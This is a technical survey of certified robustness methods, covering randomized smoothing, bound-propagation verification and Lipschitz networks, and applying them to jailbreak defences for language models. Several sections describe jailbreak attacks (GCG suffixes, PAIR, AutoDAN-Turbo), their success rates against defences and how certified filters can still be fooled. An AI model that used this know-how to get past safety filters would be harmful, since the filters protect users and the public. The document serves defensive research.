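Noise can also protect a trained model against altered inputs. In randomized smoothing, a classifier labels many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common label. The noise is much larger than the attacker's change, so the change has little effect on the vote. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved exactly how large a change can be without altering the winning label.

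### From noisy copies to a certified radius

For a single image, their procedure has four steps:

1. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value and let the classifier label the result. Do this 100 times and take the most common label as the candidate.
2. Label another 100,000 noisy copies and count how often the candidate appears.
3. From that count, compute a lower limit p on the candidate's true probability, with 99.9% confidence.
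4. If p is above one half, return the candidate with a certified ℓ2 radius of σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. It is 0 for p = 0.5, 1.28 for p = 0.9 and 2.33 for p = 0.99. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is 1.16.

The proof considers the classifier that an attacker could exploit most, among all those that give the candidate label with probability p. Changing the image by a distance r moves all its noisy copies by r in the same direction. The most exploitable classifier gives the candidate label to every copy up to some boundary in that direction and a different label to every copy beyond it. Only the noise along that direction determines which side a copy falls on, and this noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. For the candidate to have probability p, the boundary must lie σΦ⁻¹(p) from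 the original image. If the attacker moves the image to the boundary, half the copies fall on each side and the vote is tied. After any smaller move, the candidate still has a majority.

Neither the parameter count P nor the input dimension m appears in this argument. A 224 by 224 colour image also has noise in 150,527 other directions, but that noise does not affect which side of the boundary a copy falls on. The theorem holds for any classifier, regardless of its architecture or training.

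Cohen and colleagues also proved that the formula is exact, because for any larger change, some classifier with the same p would give a different answer. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022) notes that no better certificate is possible from p alone.

### The cost of sampling

Even if every copy gets the same label, a finite sample cannot prove that p is exactly 1. When n copies all agree, the lower limit at 99.9% confidence is 0.001 to the power 1/n. For 100,000 copies that is 0.99993, which caps the radius at about 3.8σ. Raising the cap quickly becomes expensive:

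| Radius | Copies needed if all agree |
|---|---|
| σ | 40 |
| 2σ | 300 |
| 3σ | 5,100 |
| 4σ | 218,000 |
| 5σ | 24 million |

These numbers do not depend on the size of the model, but the computation needed to label each copy does. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one photograph with ResNet-50, a network of about 25 million parameters. Reading a 1,000-token prompt takes Olmo 3 7B about 1.4 × 10¹³ operations, so 100,000 copies would take 1.4 × 10¹⁸. This would take about an hour on a chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second.

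Prediction without a certificate is much faster. With 100 copies, it took 0.15 seconds, but the vote was too close to decide on 12% of photographs. An attacker can cause more of these near-ties, even with a change smaller than the certified radius.

The larger drawback is lower accuracy, because the classifier has to recognise the image through the noise. The next table shows results for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. A photograph counts as certified only if the classifier also labels it correctly.

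| ℓ2 radius | Noise (σ) | Photographs certified | Accuracy with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 37% | 57% |
| 3 | 1 | 12% | 44% |

Larger models can help with smoothing. Cohen and colleagues say that smoothing did better than earlier certificates partly because it allows larger networks, which can learn to label noisy images more reliably.

### Where the input dimension returns

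For a 224 by 224 image, an ℓ2 radius of 1.16 corresponds to an ℓ∞ radius of 1.16/√m, or 0.0030, which is about 0.8 of one brightness step. Certifying robustness to a change of eight steps in every value would require an ℓ2 radius of 12.2. Even at the sampling cap, that radius requires noise with σ = 3.2, while pixel values only range from 0 to 1.

Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, proved that a different choice of noise cannot avoid this problem. Their result covers the norms from ℓ2 to ℓ∞, written ℓq here. If the noise is independent and has the same distribution in every value, then for q above 2 the largest certifiable radius shrinks at least as fast as

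1/m^(1/2 − 1/q).

The exponent is zero at q = 2, so the bound does not shrink there. For ℓ∞ the bound shrinks as 1/√m.

The proof uses a classifier that depends only on the sum of all m pixel values. The noise gives this sum a standard deviation of σ√m. Adding t to every pixel value raises the sum by tm, so a t of only σ/√m moves it by a full standard deviation, whatever the shape of the noise distribution. With σ = 0.5, p = 0.99 and one alternative label, the theorem limits the ℓ∞ radius to about 2.3 brightness steps, which is three times the radius the Gaussian certificate achieves.

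Uniform noise, which moves each value by a random amount up to a fixed maximum, does worse than Gaussian noise even for ℓ2. Kumar and colleagues' bound then shrinks as 1/√m for ℓ2 as well. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the radius for a 224 by 224 image is at most 0.0045, compared with 1.16 for Gaussian noise. Because uniform noise never moves a value past the maximum, a tiny shift in every value is enough that about half the noisy copies contain at least one value that the noise could not have produced from the original image.

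Dimension can also affect p. The noise in each copy has a length of about σ√m, which in the example is 194, or 167 times the certified radius. Whether a larger image is harder to classify under this noise depends on what the extra pixels contain. Suppose the resolution rises from 56 by 56 to 224 by 224 and each old pixel becomes 16 nearly identical ones. Averaging those 16 reduces the noise by a factor of four, so the classifier can tolerate a σ four times as large. Cohen and colleagues make this argument for using more noise at high resolution. The ℓ2 radius then grows fourfold, and since √m grows by the same factor, the ℓ∞ radius stays the same instead of shrinking. But if the extra pixels carry new details that the classifier needs, averaging would destroy them.

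### Dual smoothing

Another theorem seems to contradict the dimension-free formula. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*, cite a proof that the ℓ2 radius is always less than

(5/√m) × Ψ⁻¹(p),

where Ψ⁻¹(p) is the radius of a ball that contains a share p of the noise, apart from a tiny correction. They conclude that certificates shrink as 1/√m.

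This does not follow if σ stays fixed. Gaussian noise has a length close to σ√m, so the ball has to grow with √m, which cancels the 1/√m and leaves a bound of about 5σ. For σ = 0.5, p = 0.99 and 150,528 values, the bound is 2.5 and the certificate is 1.16. Xia and colleagues plot the bound with σ = 1/√m, which keeps the noise's length close to 1 for every image size. The dimension-free formula then also shrinks as 1/√m, because σ does.

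Their method, dual smoothing, splits each image into two half-images in a checkerboard pattern. Two classifiers label noisy copies of the halves, and the method adds their probabilities for each label. If both classifiers give the candidate label with probability p, an attacker who wants to change the label must make changes to the two halves whose lengths add up to at least 2σΦ⁻¹(p). The smallest such attack changes both halves equally, and since the halves share no pixels, its total length is √2 × σΦ⁻¹(p). In the example, the radius rises from 1.16 to 1.64, provided that each classifier still reaches 99% from half the pixels.

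On ImageNet, dual smoothing raised the share of photographs certified at radius 0.5 by 3.6 to 7.2 percentage points, depending on the training method. The highest share was 58.4%. In another comparison, ordinary and dual smoothing both had an average radius of 0.73, but accuracy was 61.6% with dual smoothing and 57.2% with ordinary smoothing.

The much larger gain at radius 2, from zero to between 21% and 29%, is mostly due to the sampling cap. Xia and colleagues tested ordinary smoothing only with σ up to 0.5, where 100,000 copies cannot certify a radius above 1.9. With σ = 1, Cohen and colleagues certified 12% of photographs even at radius 3.

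The gain of √2 may not overcome the limits imposed by dimension. If neighbouring pixels were identical, a classifier given the whole image could average them in pairs. It could then tolerate √2 times as much noise as a classifier given only half the image, and ordinary smoothing with that extra noise would give the same radius. In this ideal case, any measured improvement would have to come from the classifiers themselves, for example because combining two of them corrects some of their mistakes.

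### Noise for text

A developer cannot add Gaussian noise directly to text because tokens are discrete. They could add it to the vectors that represent the tokens, but according to *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025), the resulting certificates typically do not cover even a single insertion, deletion or substitution. Other methods use noise that changes the text itself, and their certificates guarantee robustness up to a certain number of edits.

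Masking hides a random selection of tokens in each copy, and its certificate counts substituted tokens. Suppose that a share s of the tokens stays visible and the attacker substitutes r tokens. If a copy hides all r of them, it is identical to a copy of the original text. In a long text, the probability of this is about (1 − s)^r, which can be called ρ. At worst, the attacker controls the model's answer on every other copy. If the original answer had probability p, it still has at least p − (1 − ρ), so it is certain to keep its majority as long as

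p + ρ > 1.5.

Since p cannot exceed 1, ρ must be greater than one half. The certificate can therefore cover at most six substitutions when 10% of the tokens are visible, and none when half or more are visible.

Deletion noise removes randomly chosen tokens instead of hiding them. Texts of different lengths can then turn into the same shorter text, so the certificate can also cover insertions and deletions by the attacker. If noise removes 90% of the tokens and p is 0.9, the certificate covers four substitutions, five insertions or 15 deletions. Insertions are easier to cover than substitutions because they keep all the original tokens. Deletions are easier still because the attacker adds nothing that could mislead the model.

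Many attacks on language models add a suffix to a harmful request, and a suffix of 20 tokens is 20 insertions. Even if p is 1, a certificate can cover 20 insertions only if the noise deletes at least 96.6% of the tokens, which would leave about seven tokens of a 200-token prompt.

At a fixed rate of masking or deletion, a certificate covers the same number of edits however long the text is, so it covers a smaller share of a longer text. But if the model needs only a fixed number of visible tokens, the rate can rise with length. With 50 visible tokens, masking can cover at most six substitutions in a 500-token text and 68 in a 5,000-token text.

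This works for a long review, where evidence of the writer's opinion appears throughout, but not for a 20-token harmful request hidden in a 5,000-token document, because about four in five copies would show none of the request.

Huang and colleagues' method, AdaptDel, raises the deletion rate for longer texts in this way. They tested it on reviews, spam and unreliable news with RoBERTa, a language model much smaller than current ones. The average certified radius was over 50% larger than with existing methods, and accuracy fell by at most two percentage points. They report that the median number of texts covered by a certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. In a text of 200 tokens with a vocabulary of 50,000, each extra edit multiplies the number of texts covered by roughly a million, so 30 orders of magnitude corresponds to only about five more edits.

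### Certificates against every attack within the limit

A safety filter only needs to resist attacks that make a harmful prompt look safe, so the developer can block a prompt if more than, say, 5% of its noisy copies look harmful. Protecting against a 20-token adversarial suffix then requires deleting 86% of the tokens instead of 97%. But the filter also blocks any harmless prompt that looks harmful in more than 5% of its copies.

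*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) computes certificates for filters based on language models, using noise that masks random tokens or replaces them with other random tokens. The worst case is a hypothetical filter that flags noisy copies of the original prompt with the same probability as the real filter, but flags as few noisy copies of the attacked prompt as possible. The real filter must flag copies of the attacked prompt at least as often as this one, so the certificate covers every attack within the limit on changed tokens.

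These limits are small. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the average certificate for a filter based on OpenAI's GPT-4o covered 2.02 changed tokens. In a separate setting where the attacker could change only tokens in a padded area of the prompt, the average for a filter based on Llama 3 8B was 6.41 tokens.

Measured robustness looked much better than this. The researchers also attacked complete chat models with an automated search for harmful suffixes. Most defences without randomness failed on every prompt, but models protected by randomised defences still refused 62% to 88% of prompts. Chen and colleagues do not believe these figures reflect the true worst case. A 20-token suffix is long enough to ask the model to refuse and explain the danger, which could make a harmful request look safe to a filter. They conclude that the randomness probably made successful attacks harder to find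 without removing them.

Erase-and-check is a certified filter that uses no random noise. In its simplest form, it checks the whole prompt, then the prompt with the last token removed, then the last two, and so on up to a limit. It blocks the prompt if any version looks harmful. If the filter flags a harmful request that has no suffix, it will also block that request with any suffix up to the limit, because one of the versions it checks is the request alone. With a limit of 20 tokens, this takes 21 checks. If the attacker can instead insert 20 tokens anywhere in a 200-token prompt, there are about 10²⁸ combinations to check.

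Each extra check adds a chance of blocking a harmless prompt. In *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) measured how often models followed ordinary instructions correctly. This defence lowered the rate from 38.1% to 19.3% for Vicuna, a model with 7 billion parameters, and from 63.2% to 47.2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Models that accept both images and text need a single certificate that covers both. In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain that separate certificates are not enough because a change to the image just within its limit can leave the vote almost tied, and a small change to the text can then reverse the result. Their certificate covers every attack that stays within both a limit on changed tokens and an ℓ2 limit on changes to the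 image. They tested it on image-text pairs that are harmless separately but harmful together. A simpler method, which shows the model random parts of the image and text, could not certify any of these examples.

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) report much larger certificates in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, but their proof does not support those certificates. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to recognise harmful prompts with many tokens masked. With 70% of the tokens visible, they report certificates against five changed tokens for 73.5% of test prompts.

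With only two possible answers, their stated theorem requires p + ρ > 1, but its proof gives the stricter condition p + ρ > 1.5. The weaker condition is not enough. If 70% of the tokens are visible, a single changed token appears in 70% of the copies. If the model obeys whenever it sees that token, the majority answer changes, even if the model refused every copy of the original prompt. The table compares their reported certificates with the most that the stricter condition allows for a long prompt. The last column gives the model's accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge test on which random guessing scores 25%.

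| Tokens visible | Reported median certificate | Most that the proof allows | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 tokens | 6 tokens | 34.2% |
| 20% | 24 tokens | 3 tokens | 48.6% |
| 30% | 21 tokens | 1 token | 56.1% |
| 50% | 15 tokens | none | 65.8% |
| 70% | 8 tokens | none | 67.9% |

The method may still be a useful defence. With 70% of the tokens visible, it reduced the success rate of GCG, an automated search that produces nonsensical suffixes, from 84.2% to 1.2%. But this result covers only one attack, and the method gives valid certificates only at settings where the model has lost much of its ability.

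### Certificates that assume attacks are fragile

SmoothLLM is a defence that changes random characters instead of tokens. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *SmoothLLM* after finding that replacing 10% of the characters in a GCG suffix reduced the attack's success rate to below 1% on two open models. SmoothLLM makes several copies of a prompt, changes a fixed share of the characters in each, and runs the model on every copy. A separate test classifies each response as harmful or harmless, and SmoothLLM returns one of the responses with the majority classification.

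Its certificate gives the probability that the defence succeeds, but relies on the assumption that the attack suffix is what Robey and colleagues call k-unstable, meaning that it fails whenever at least k of its characters change and works otherwise. They describe this as a simplifying assumption. If it holds, the probability of success depends only on how many of the random changes land in the suffix.

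For example, suppose a 240-character prompt includes a 100-character suffix, and k = 8. Changing 10% of the characters means 24 changes, of which about ten land in the suffix. At least eight land there in 86% of copies, and a vote of ten copies then succeeds 99.9% of the time. If the suffix is 50 characters long and k is still 8, only 10% of copies have at least eight changes in the suffix, and the vote succeeds about 0.1% of the time.

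The certificate therefore weakens when a suffix is shorter or still works after more changes. The length of the whole prompt matters little if the share of changed characters stays the same. If the defender instead makes only 24 changes in a 2,400-character prompt, about one lands in a 100-character suffix, and the guarantee disappears.

The assumption is false for real attacks. Kumarappan and Mehrotra tested Llama 2 and Vicuna, each with 7 billion parameters, in *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (November 2025) and found that attack success declines gradually as more characters change. When the changed characters were adjacent, the fitted curve for GCG on Llama 2 levelled off at about 4% instead of reaching zero. PAIR, in which a second language model writes persuasive prompts in ordinary language, remained effective after even more changes.

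Instead of the old assumption, they assume that the attack still works with probability at most ε after at least k changes. In their example, an organisation accepts an ε of 5%. The fitted curve for scattered changes falls below 5% at six characters, so k is six. They estimate that about ten copies are then enough for the defence to succeed at least 95% of the time.

This is more realistic, but the certificate still applies only to attacks like those measured. Its ε comes from experiments in which the attacker did not adapt to the defence. The experiments also average over many suffixes, while the theorem requires an ε that holds for the particular suffix in use. If one suffix in 20 always survived and the rest always failed, the average success rate would be 5%, but an attacker who found a surviving suffix could succeed every time by reusing it.

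Lin and colleagues' own defence has a guarantee with a similar gap. It changes characters and words at random, then repairs each copy, for example by correcting its spelling or paraphrasing it, before the model responds. Their theorem states that a vote of N copies refuses a harmful prompt with probability at least 1 − ε if a single copy leads to refusal with probability at least

1/2 + √(ln(1/ε)/(2N)).

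For ten copies and an ε of 5%, this is 89%. The theorem holds for any attack that meets this condition, but it does not prove that any particular attack meets it. It mainly describes how voting makes an already reliable refusal more reliable.

In tests, some attacks did not meet the condition. Lin and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna, Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, as well as GPT-3.5 Turbo. With the better version of their defence, GCG succeeded on at most 1% of prompts and PAIR on 2% to 20%. AutoDAN-Turbo, which combines several jailbreak strategies, succeeded on 1% of prompts for Llama 2, 31% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 38% for both Vicuna and Qwen2.5. When PAIR adapted to the defence, its highest success rate rose only from 20% to 22%.

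## Certificates computed from the network's weights

Randomized smoothing uses only a network's outputs, so each certificate takes thousands of noisy runs and has a small chance of being wrong. A program that reads the network's weights can instead calculate what the network does to every input within the attacker's limit. If the program is correct, its certificate has no chance of being wrong.

There are two main ways to compute a certificate from a network's weights. Bound propagation takes a trained network and calculates the range of outputs that an attacker could reach. The other method restricts the weights during training so that a change to the input can never cause a larger change in the output.

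### Carrying a range through the layers

*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) illustrates bound propagation with two inputs and two units. Adding ReLUs to this example gives a network small enough to check by hand. The attacker can set the inputs x₁ and x₂ to any values between −1 and 1. The hidden units are a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and b = ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The score of a wrong label is a + b, and the correct label has a fixed score of 2.5, so a certificate has to prove that a + b stays below 2.5.

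Interval bound propagation calculates a lower and an upper bound on each unit's value, one layer at a time. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie between −2 and 2, so a and b each lie between 0 and 2, and their sum is at most 4. This bound is correct but too loose. The two units cannot both equal 2, because x₂ would have to be 1 and −1 at once, but the intervals do not include how a and b depend on each other.

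Linear bound propagation keeps the connection by writing every bound as a formula in the original inputs. A ReLU is not linear, so the method replaces it with a straight line that lies on or above it throughout the unit's range. For inputs y between −2 and 2, that line is y/2 + 1. Then

a + b ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

This is better than 4 but still above 2.5. The remaining looseness comes from the straight lines, and a method called branch and bound removes it by considering separately the cases where a unit is on or off:

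1. If x₁ + x₂ is negative, then a = 0. The line for b gives a bound of 2, so this case is safe.
2. If x₁ + x₂ is zero or more, then a is exactly x₁ + x₂. The bound is still 3, so this case has to be split again.
3. If x₁ − x₂ is also zero or more, the output is exactly 2x₁, which is at most 2.
4. If x₁ − x₂ is negative, then b = 0 and the output is x₁ + x₂, which is also at most 2.

The wrong label's score therefore never exceeds 2, and the network has its certificate.

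Only units that the attacker could switch on or off need splitting into two cases, because a unit that stays on or stays off for every allowed input is already linear. If the attacker could switch 50 units, there may be 2⁵⁰ cases, about a quadrillion. Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case.

### How looseness grows with depth and width

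Suppose a layer turns x₁ and x₂ into their sum and difference, each divided by √2. This preserves the length of the input, and applying the layer twice returns the original values. Interval bounds nevertheless widen by a factor of √2 at each layer. They are twice as wide as the true range after two layers and 65,536 times as wide after 32.

Wider layers make this worse. If a layer with 4,096 units preserves length and all its weights have the same magnitude, each interval grows by a factor of 64. Two such layers in a row can return the original input, in which case the intervals are 4,096 times too wide.

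Trained networks are less regular than this, but Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured a similar effect in networks that read handwritten digits. When they replaced linear bounds with interval bounds for some of the inner units, the final bounds changed only by rounding error with two layers, by 4 to 6 with four layers, and by 750 to 790 with six.

Linear bounds would be exact in the sum-and-difference example because it has no ReLUs. In real networks, each undecided ReLU leaves a gap between the line and the true function. These gaps widen the ranges of later units, so more of them are undecided.

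### What verifiers could handle in 2026

VNN-COMP is an annual competition for verification programs. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the program has to prove the property or find an input that violates it. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 programs. α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a GPU, won and solved 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with an AI coding tool, came a close second, and PyRAT was third.

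The next table shows how α,β-CROWN did on seven of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Input values | Proved | Violation found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision warnings | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
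| Photographs, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Photographs, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters doesn't reliably predict how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014, is about 1,800 times as large as the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN solved all the VGG-16 tasks. The attacks in these tasks ranged from changing a single pixel to changing every value in the image. A small enough change leaves most units firmly on or off, however many units the network has. Fifteen of the 18 proofs took less than 30 seconds each, and the other three took more than 1,000 seconds each.

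The transformers were hard to verify even though they had only two or three layers and three attention heads, and the benchmark's designers had replaced the usual normalisation with a simpler operation. The attacker could change each input value by at most 1/255, a single brightness step. Attention multiplies activations together and passes the results through an exponential function, so a verifier has to approximate much more than ReLUs.

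Another program, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer tasks in about a second each. This result needs checking, because ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. The transformer benchmark might not reveal such errors, since its designers had removed most images for which they could find an attack.

The transformer benchmark and the two photograph benchmarks also exclude images that a basic method could easily verify. The shares solved therefore apply to harder images, and the share of ordinary images with a certificate could be higher.

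The sentence benchmark is the closest to language, but the programs verified only a small classifier. A separate language model had already converted each sentence into a vector, and the programs had to show that the classifier gives the right label everywhere in a box containing the vectors of known paraphrases. There is no guarantee that a new paraphrase's vector will fall inside the box.

An NP-complete problem can still have easy instances. One benchmark turns logical formulas with up to 100 variables into networks with a single hidden layer. Each network's output can reach a certain value only if some combination of true and false values satisfies the formula. Finding such a combination is a standard NP-complete problem, but four programs solved all 100 tasks.

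The programs can also be wrong. Even α,β-CROWN lost points for one incorrect answer, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden violations. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but real networks round their calculations, which can matter when two scores are almost equal. The organisers hope to eventually require proofs that a separate program can check.

### When a wider network is harder to certify

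Developers can make verification easier by training a network to keep its bounds tight. Ladner and colleagues report results for image classifiers trained this way, allowing up to 1,000 seconds to verify each image. The next table compares two versions of one design on small photographs, where an attacker may change each pixel value by up to 2/255.

| Network | Accuracy with no attack | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
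|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wider | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |

The wider network has lower certified accuracy but may be more robust. If all the undecided images were safe, its robust accuracy would be 74.6%, compared with 72.6% for the standard network. The verifier ran out of time too often to show which network is more robust. With changes of up to 8/255, few images were undecided for either network, and the two networks' certified accuracies were within a percentage point of each other.

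### Verification on more than one GPU

Verification also needs a lot of memory, and Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested two ways of dividing the work between GPUs. They used only two GPUs, so their results do not show how well either method would work on a large cluster.

Their first method splits the calculation itself. On a network with one hidden layer of 262,144 units and about 1.07 billion weights, it reduced peak memory from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes per GPU. This was a test of memory, and a network with one hidden layer avoids the looser bounds that deeper networks produce. In deeper networks, the method uses interval bounds for some inner units, which caused the differences of 750 to 790 in the digit network.

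The second method splits only the storage of the weights and reassembles each layer when the program needs it. Its bounds were bit-for-bit identical to those from one GPU. On wide networks, peak memory fell by 34% to 39%.

Neither figure applies to branch and bound, where the weights take up little of the memory. α,β-CROWN tightens its bounds by adjusting the slopes of its straight lines separately for each unit and each case. In one network for recognizing digits, the weights took up 1.5 megabytes and the slopes about 1.5 gigabytes. Splitting the weights between two GPUs saved no memory. Verifying a transformer with only 75,000 parameters took about a gigabyte of memory.

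Computing linear bounds for Olmo 3 7B on a 1,000-token prompt would take roughly a month on a chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. The method requires one backward pass for each unit whose range must be bounded, and at this prompt length the model has at least 1,000 × 4,096 × 32 such units, or 131 million. If each pass covers half the network on average, the total is about 10²¹ operations. This is feasible for one prompt, but the resulting bound would probably be too loose to guarantee anything. Even for transformers with two or three layers, α,β-CROWN left more than a third of the tasks unsolved.

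### Networks that cannot magnify a change

A function has Lipschitz constant K if its output never changes by more than K times the change in its input. If a network's K is known, its certified ℓ2 radius can be computed directly from its scores, without range calculations. Suppose that K is 1 for the whole vector of scores and the top label leads by 0.5. The smallest change that removes this lead lowers the top score by 0.25 and raises the runner-up's by 0.25, which is an ℓ2 change of 0.5/√2, or about 0.35. Because K is 1, the input must change by at least as much, so the certified radius is about 0.35.

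The certificate requires a single run of the network, and its formula includes neither the parameter count P nor the input dimension m. The difficulty is finding a small K for a network that is still accurate.

The usual method is to multiply the Lipschitz constants of the layers. For a linear layer, this constant is the largest factor by which the layer stretches any vector. The product is a valid bound, but it assumes that every layer stretches the same change as much as possible. Suppose one layer doubles the first entry of a vector and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave every vector unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but the product is 4. For 32 such layers, the product is about 4 billion. A lead of 10 points would give a certified radius of less than two billionths.

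Scaling every layer down to a constant of 1 does not help. In this example, it would halve every layer's output, so the whole network would shrink its input by a factor of 4 billion and give almost the same scores to every image.

Orthogonal layers avoid this problem because they rotate or reflect vectors without changing their lengths. Each layer has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1, so the product of the constants is also 1, which is the true value for the layers combined, at any depth or width.

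The operations between these layers must also avoid shrinking the differences between inputs too much. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) replace the ReLU with an operation that takes the absolute value of some entries and leaves the others unchanged. An image network also has to combine information from neighbouring positions, usually with small filters called convolutions. Hu et al. prove that a filter applied separately to each channel preserves all distances only if it has a single nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the image and possibly changes its sign. LipNeXt therefore moves some of its features by one position in each direction and mixes them using orthogonal matrices.

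Keeping the matrices orthogonal during training used to take a lot of computation. LipNeXt adjusts them with small rotations, which it approximates using at most five extra matrix multiplications per update. Once per pass through the data, it corrects the accumulated errors by replacing each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

### Certified accuracy at a billion parameters

Earlier Lipschitz networks gained little from size. On a reduced, 200-class version of ImageNet, a network with 1.1 billion parameters had a certified accuracy of 23.2% at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, while a different design with 39 million parameters reached 24.7%. LipNeXt reached 32.0% with 64 million parameters and 35.0% with 256 million.

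The next table gives results for the full ImageNet. Hu and colleagues trained a separate version of LipNeXt for each radius.

| Network | Parameters | Certified at 36/255 | Accuracy with no attack | Certified at 1 | Accuracy with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 35.0% | 45.6% | 14.2% | 18.8% |
| BRONet | 86 million | 37.6% | 49.3% | – | – |
| BRONet, with extra synthetic data | 86 million | 40.7% | 52.3% | – | – |
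| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 40.3% | 55.9% | 21.1% | 40.2% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 41.2% | 57.0% | 22.4% | 41.0% |

These certificates survive scaling to billions of parameters, but the extra size improves them only modestly. At the smaller radius, the largest LipNeXt beats a BRONet trained with extra data by half a percentage point, although it has over 20 times as many parameters. The gain is larger at radius 1, where the only earlier network in the comparison is LiResNet.

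Hu and colleagues also varied the size of LipNeXt on 400 of the ImageNet classes, with the number of layers fixed at 32 and a radius of 1:

| Parameters | Certified accuracy | Accuracy with no attack |
|---|---|---|
| 64 million | 22.9% | 40.5% |
| 128 million | 24.5% | 43.5% |
| 256 million | 26.2% | 45.8% |
| 512 million | 28.2% | 48.5% |
| 1 billion | 30.0% | 51.7% |

Each doubling added between 1.6 and 2 percentage points of certified accuracy, with no sign of levelling off. If that rate continued, reaching 50% would take about 11 more doublings, or two trillion parameters. Adding depth helped less. At a fixed width of 2,048, certified accuracy rose from 22.4% with 8 layers to 26.2% with 32, but only to 26.8% with 128.

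More parameters can also reduce certified accuracy when data are scarce. On a dataset of small photographs, increasing LipNeXt from 64 million to 256 million parameters raised ordinary accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered certified accuracy at a radius of 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting, and further scaling helped again once they added synthetic images.

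Randomized smoothing still certifies more images at radius 1. Cohen and colleagues' much smaller network certified 37%, compared with 22.4% for the largest LipNeXt, but smoothing needed 100,000 runs of the network per image instead of one.

Both radii are small. If the change is spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image, the first radius allows each value to shift by about two thirds of a brightness step, and the second by less than a tenth of a step.

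### Why attention has no global bound

LipNeXt is not a transformer. Hu and colleagues avoided attention because its Lipschitz constant is hard to control, as a small example shows. Suppose a text has three tokens, represented by the numbers 0, L and −L. The attention score between two tokens is the product of their numbers, and attention averages the tokens with weights proportional to the exponentials of these scores. The first token's scores are all 0, so the weights are equal and the average is 0.

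If an attacker changes the first token from 0 to a tiny number t, the output becomes about (2L² + 1)t/3. Attention multiplies the change by 67 if L is 10, and by about 6,700 if L is 100. Since L has no upper limit, no Lipschitz constant holds for all inputs.

Many language models normalise vectors before attention, which limits L. But normalisation magnifies the differences between short vectors, so its own Lipschitz constant can be very large.

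The other parts of a transformer add to the problem. Each layer has an attention step and a second step that processes each token separately, and the layer adds each step's output to its input. Even if both steps had a Lipschitz constant of 1, each addition could double a change in the step's input. Olmo 3 7B has 32 layers and therefore 64 additions, so the product would be 2⁶⁴, or about 2 × 10¹⁹.

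A developer could train a language model with stricter Lipschitz limits, but this might remove abilities it needs. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) argues that these limits force the model to spread its attention more evenly across tokens. Copying one word from a long document, or following a step in an algorithm, requires putting nearly all the attention weight on a few tokens.

Small ℓ2 changes are also a poor model of attacks on text, and replacing even one token should sometimes change the answer. For example, two instructions that differ only in the word "not" may require opposite responses, in which case a valid certificate for one cannot cover the other.

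Image classification also requires only one decision per input, whereas a language model makes a new decision for every token. If the top choice for any token scores only slightly above the runner-up, as when two words would serve equally well, that small margin limits the certificate for the whole answer.

*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* concludes that practical verification needs a set of prompts with a simple formal description, such as all prompts that fit a given pattern. Otherwise, a verifier that can only query the model may have to test every possible prompt up to the chosen length.

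### Proofs that use an explanation of the network

Bound propagation treats all weights alike, but a proof could be shorter if researchers understood how the network works. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tests this idea on a one-layer transformer that outputs the largest number in a short list. The simplest proof runs the model on every possible list, which means 16.8 million lists if each has four numbers from 0 to 63. A proof that uses an explanation of how attention selects the largest number can cover many lists in one step.

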